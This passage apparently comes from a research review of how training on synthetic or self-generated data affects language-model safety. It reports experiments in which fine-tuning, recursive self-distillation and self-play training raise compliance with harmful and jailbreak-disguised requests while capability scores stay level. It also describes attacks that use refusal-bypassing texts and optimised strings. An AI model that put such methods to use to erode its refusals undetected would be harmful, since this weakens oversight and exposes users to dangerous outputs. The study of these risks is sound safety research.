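Schaffelder and Gatt fine-tuned the 8- and 70-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 3.1 on about 13,500 ordinary questions, with answers from people, one model or four models. When the answers came from one model, it was the 8-, 70- or 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, so in two cases a model was trained on its own answers.

They tested the resulting models on 886 plain harmful requests and 1,120 disguised ones, made by pairing each of 40 requests with each of 28 published texts meant to bypass refusals. A judge model rated each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share rated 4 or 5. The score for varied wording runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when answers to different questions share fewer short phrases.

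| Model and source of answers | Perplexity on human text | Varied wording | Harmful answers, plain requests | Harmful answers, disguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, not fine-tuned | 8.3 | 55.1 | 1.3% | 38.0% |
| 8B, one small model (itself) | 11.0 | 53.7 | 3.9% | 66.3% |
| 8B, four small models | 6.9 | 53.0 | 2.1% | 59.4% |
| 8B, people | 4.3 | 52.1 | 47.2% | 54.5% |
| 70B, not fine-tuned | 5.9 | 58.4 | 5.5% | 14.1% |
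| 70B, one small model | 6.9 | 55.1 | 7.7% | 64.1% |
| 70B, four small models | 5.1 | 56.2 | 1.9% | 39.6% |
| 70B, one medium model (itself) | 5.9 | 55.1 | 5.9% | 21.9% |
| 70B, four medium models | 4.4 | 58.9 | 4.5% | 28.8% |
| 70B, one large model | 5.7 | 57.2 | 3.5% | 30.1% |
| 70B, four large models | 4.9 | 61.7 | 6.0% | 50.8% |
| 70B, people | 3.7 | 61.5 | 23.7% | 48.4% |

Using four sources instead of one gave some protection against collapse. It improved the prediction of human text in all four comparisons and made the wording more varied in three. The wording scores come from only 100 answers per model, and the variety of meaning in the answers did not differ significantly.

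Safety followed a different pattern. Models trained on answers from four source models were safer on disguised requests than those trained on answers from one when the source models were small, but less safe when they were medium or large. The 70B model trained on answers from four large models had the most varied wording of all, yet its rate of harmful answers to disguised requests rose from 14% to 51%. Training on human answers gave the best prediction of human text but reduced safety on plain requests by far the most, while training on synthetic answers had little effect on those requests.

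Protecting a model from collapse and protecting its alignment are separate problems. Measures of collapse average over ordinary text, which contains hardly any refusals, so a model can improve on them while becoming less likely to refuse harmful requests. The two goals may also conflict. Fine-tuning on human answers changes a chat model's style more than fine-tuning on synthetic ones does, and Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that this larger change may be why it refuses less.

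The models trained on human answers often wrote harmful answers that were useless, such as a list of 52 nearly identical tips for stealing from an office. Schaffelder and Gatt therefore also counted answers that were both harmful and well written. Their figures imply that the 8B model's answers to disguised requests met both conditions about 57% of the time after training on its own output, 46% after training on four sources, 35% with no fine-tuning and 20% after training on human answers.

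Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that several large models might give conflicting signals about safety, which would make their combined data worse than data from one model. But the training questions were ordinary ones, so the answers would have included few refusals that could conflict. They acknowledge that the four sources also differed in style and in their own alignment training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of variety.

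When the two models trained on their own answers, the 8B model's rate of harmful answers to disguised requests rose by 28 points, while the 70B model's rose by 8, the smallest increase from any of its datasets. Both had only one round of this training, and the risk could grow if a model repeatedly learned from its own output.

### Self-distillation with a harmless cue

In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) found that repeated self-distillation can drastically weaken alignment. In self-distillation, the same model acts as teacher and student. The teacher's prompt contains extra text that the student doesn't see, and training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's. In the recursive version, the updated student becomes the next teacher.

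The team trained Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B on 20 harmful requests that both models initially refused or answered safely. The extra text was a harmless cue, such as a word of praise or a remark about liking owls. Adding the cue to prompts did not make the original models less safe.

When praise was the cue and the teacher wrote the practice answers, Qwen3's rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 31% to 97%, and Phi-4's rose from 26% to 94%. When the student wrote the practice answers, the rate rose to about half. The test used 440 requests, none of which appeared in training. Scores on mathematics and instruction-following did not fall, so ordinary ability tests would not have revealed the change.

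Misalignment increased over successive passes through the 20 requests. The 97% figure for Qwen3 came after six passes, and the Phi-4 figure came after four. Among the models that still wrote coherent text, the team chose the pass with the highest misalignment on a separate validation set, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to a typical result.

A more realistic version replaced the fixed cue with comments from a simulated user instructed to be friendly and accept refusals. Compliance still rose to as much as 64%. Randomly chosen harmless training requests did not raise compliance, but a specially selected set did.

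Compliance did not rise in any of three controls. The first used a cue telling the model not to help. The second used ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the original teacher's safe answers, which slightly reduced compliance. The third kept the original model as a fixed teacher, so the damage depends on the teacher changing along with the student.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose that the cue slightly shifts the probabilities of the first few tokens, and that each round amplifies the shift. They found that the trained model differed most from the original at those positions, which fits the shallow alignment account. The effect also grew with model size, perhaps because larger models respond more strongly to the prompt. But the explanation is incomplete, because the cue did not initially make the models more compliant, and it is unclear why amplifying its effect would do so.

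The team did not measure how varied the outputs were, but it excluded any model that wrote broken or endlessly repetitive text more than 5% of the time. The models became unsafe before they reached that threshold, so severe collapse cannot explain the result.

A subtler narrowing of the models' output is still possible, but it would not explain the rise on its own. SFT on 20 fixed answers should also narrow a model's output, and it made the models slightly safer. Sampling error alone cannot explain the rise either, because it is not biased in any direction, so something else must have pushed the models towards compliance.

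### Models that set their own tasks

Self-training can also weaken safety when the data has nothing to do with harmful requests. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) tested four models trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems and learns to solve them through RL. The share of safe answers on a standard set of harmful requests fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. The paper also tested two of the models on requests for malicious code, and their refusal rates fell from 31.3% to 0.6% and from 32.5% to 5.0%.

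Two 7-billion-parameter models given the same training, and tested every ten steps, became gradually less safe over 200 steps. Some of the starting models were base models, so part of the caution that was lost came from pretraining rather than alignment training.

Shao and colleagues inspected one model's self-generated problems and solutions and found nothing harmful. They then trained the original model on the correct solutions, using SFT instead of RL. Its safe rate fell from 70.5% to 52.3%, compared with 63.5% after RL. They think pressure to perform well on the task may be the main cause of the decline, but both methods apply that pressure, so the comparison mainly shows that the training method matters.

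In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar loop on Qwen3 8B for 20 rounds, with one model writing questions and another answering them. Under an attack that adds an optimised string to the prompt, the average harmfulness of the answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. The model was already very vulnerable to this attack at the start. Wang and colleagues did not track how varied the answers were, so the experiment cannot show whether variety and safety declined together.

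### Narrowing during alignment training

A model may already have lost much of its variety before anyone trains it on its own output. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt from 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models at each stage of training. They measured variety of meaning by the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

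| Stage | Model that reasons first | Model that answers directly | RL applied to the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | −62 | −38 | not used |
| DPO | −4 | −23 | not used |
| RL | +4 | −5 | −7 |
| Variety kept | 38% | 34% | 93% |

The reasoning model's SFT data came from two other models. The direct-answer model started from the reasoning model after its SFT, then trained on answers from a wider range of sources and recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety. This suggests that source diversity helps, although retraining on any new data might also restore some variety.

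The answers narrowed in meaning more than in wording. In story writing, the score for variety in wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished reasoning model, while the score for variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Refusals could likewise vary in wording while all making the same point.

Some of the loss in variety is desirable, because removing wrong answers also reduces variety. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers with one another, 38% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems and 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions.

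These results don't show that learning to refuse narrows a model, because very little of the reasoning model's SFT data concerned safety and none of the 15 tasks tested how it handles harmful requests. The narrowing came from the whole process that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) likewise reports that answers to open-ended questions were already very similar after SFT, before any preference training.

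Preference training can narrow output for a mathematical reason that *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) explains. Suppose a share p of people prefer response A to response B, and the model initially gives both the same probability. Standard preference training includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the initial model. At the optimum, the odds of A are

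$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If 60% of people prefer A and β is 0.1, a typical value, the odds of the model choosing A are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so it would choose A about 98% of the time. A slight preference for brief refusals over refusals that suggest where to get help would therefore nearly eliminate the helpful suggestions.

Real training does not always make a model's outputs less varied. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) counted answers as different only when they differed in a way that mattered for the task. By that measure, DPO and a common form of RL did not make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's answers less varied, and sometimes made them more varied. However, the model had already been through post-training and may have had little variety left to lose. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion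 in LLMs* (2026) reports that SFT can bring a model's variety closer to that of the target data, whether the model starts out less varied or more varied than the data. Varied refusals in the alignment data might therefore be enough to keep SFT from narrowing a model's refusals.

Applying RL directly to the Olmo base model preserved 93% of its variety. Absolute Zero also applies RL without an SFT stage. If it has a similar effect, the models that Shao and colleagues tested lost safety while keeping most of their variety.

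### The rare-case argument

According to a simple argument, collapse must damage alignment because it removes rare cases, which include safe responses to unusual requests. Wang and colleagues formalize this argument. Once the probability of a group of safe responses falls to around 1/N, a sample of N responses will often miss the whole group. Nothing in the data then directly maintains those responses, and they fade.

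The premise that collapse removes rare cases holds for a model that copies the proportions in its samples. But a language model uses the same weights for many responses, so it could keep refusing to explain one poison because its training data contains refusals about others. Wang and colleagues' proof assumes that a group of responses fades if the sample contains neither the group nor anything near it. If "near" includes every refusal, almost every sample would contain something near the group, and the argument would be much weaker.

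They also prove that a system cut off from outside input cannot gain information about human values, though the amount it has could stay constant rather than decline.

In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small base models on text that the models had generated without any prompt. The Pythia models' ability to recite training passages word for word fell by more than 95%, while their scores on general tests held steady or improved. The experiment did not measure refusal, but refusal should survive this kind of training if it works like a general skill, and may not if it is a collection of memorised cases.

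The premise that safe responses to unusual requests are rare confuses the frequency of the request with the frequency of the response. A model may usually respond safely to a request that users seldom make. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 concerns a particular poison, and that the model refuses 99% of those requests. Refusals are then 99 times as common as harmful answers, so random sampling would tend to eliminate the harmful answers first. In alignment training, the developer usually supplies the prompts and can include a request as often as necessary, however rare it is among ordinary users.

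The premise does hold where the model seldom behaves safely. Suppose it refuses only 20% of harmful requests written as poems. If each new model reproduced the refusal rate in a sample of the previous model's responses, these refusals would have an 80% chance of eventually disappearing. For a request that the model refuses 90% of the time, that chance would be 10%, and otherwise the model would end up always refusing. Sampling error would thus tend to eliminate refusals where they are rare and make them universal where they are common, without changing the average refusal rate.

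Even when safe responses do disappear, whether alignment weakens depends on what replaces them. Wang and colleagues say that probability can either move to unsafe responses or concentrate on fewer kinds of safe response. Their measure of safety gets worse in both cases because it compares the model with an ideal distribution. A harmfulness score would detect only the shift to unsafe responses. For example, a model that gave the same refusal to every harmful request would be scored as perfectly harmless, even though it had lost nearly all the variety in its safe responses.

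That second outcome could still make alignment less durable, because refusals that have become more alike could be easier to remove later. Suppose repeated copying reduced ten equally common refusals to the equivalent of one and a half, as in the earlier example. In the simplest case of Huang and colleagues' theory, with 20 equally likely unsafe responses, the narrowed model would lose alignment under harmful fine-tuning nearly five times as fast as the original.

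There is little direct evidence that training on synthetic or self-generated data weakens alignment. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) describes a method in which a student model learns safe behaviour from a teacher. Training the teacher for five epochs instead of two reduced the student's safety score on BeaverTails from 77.8% to 55.7%, which the paper attributes to a "collapse of diversity". However, overtraining could have harmed the teacher in other ways, and the score reflects how well the student learned safe behaviour, not how long it retained that behaviour.
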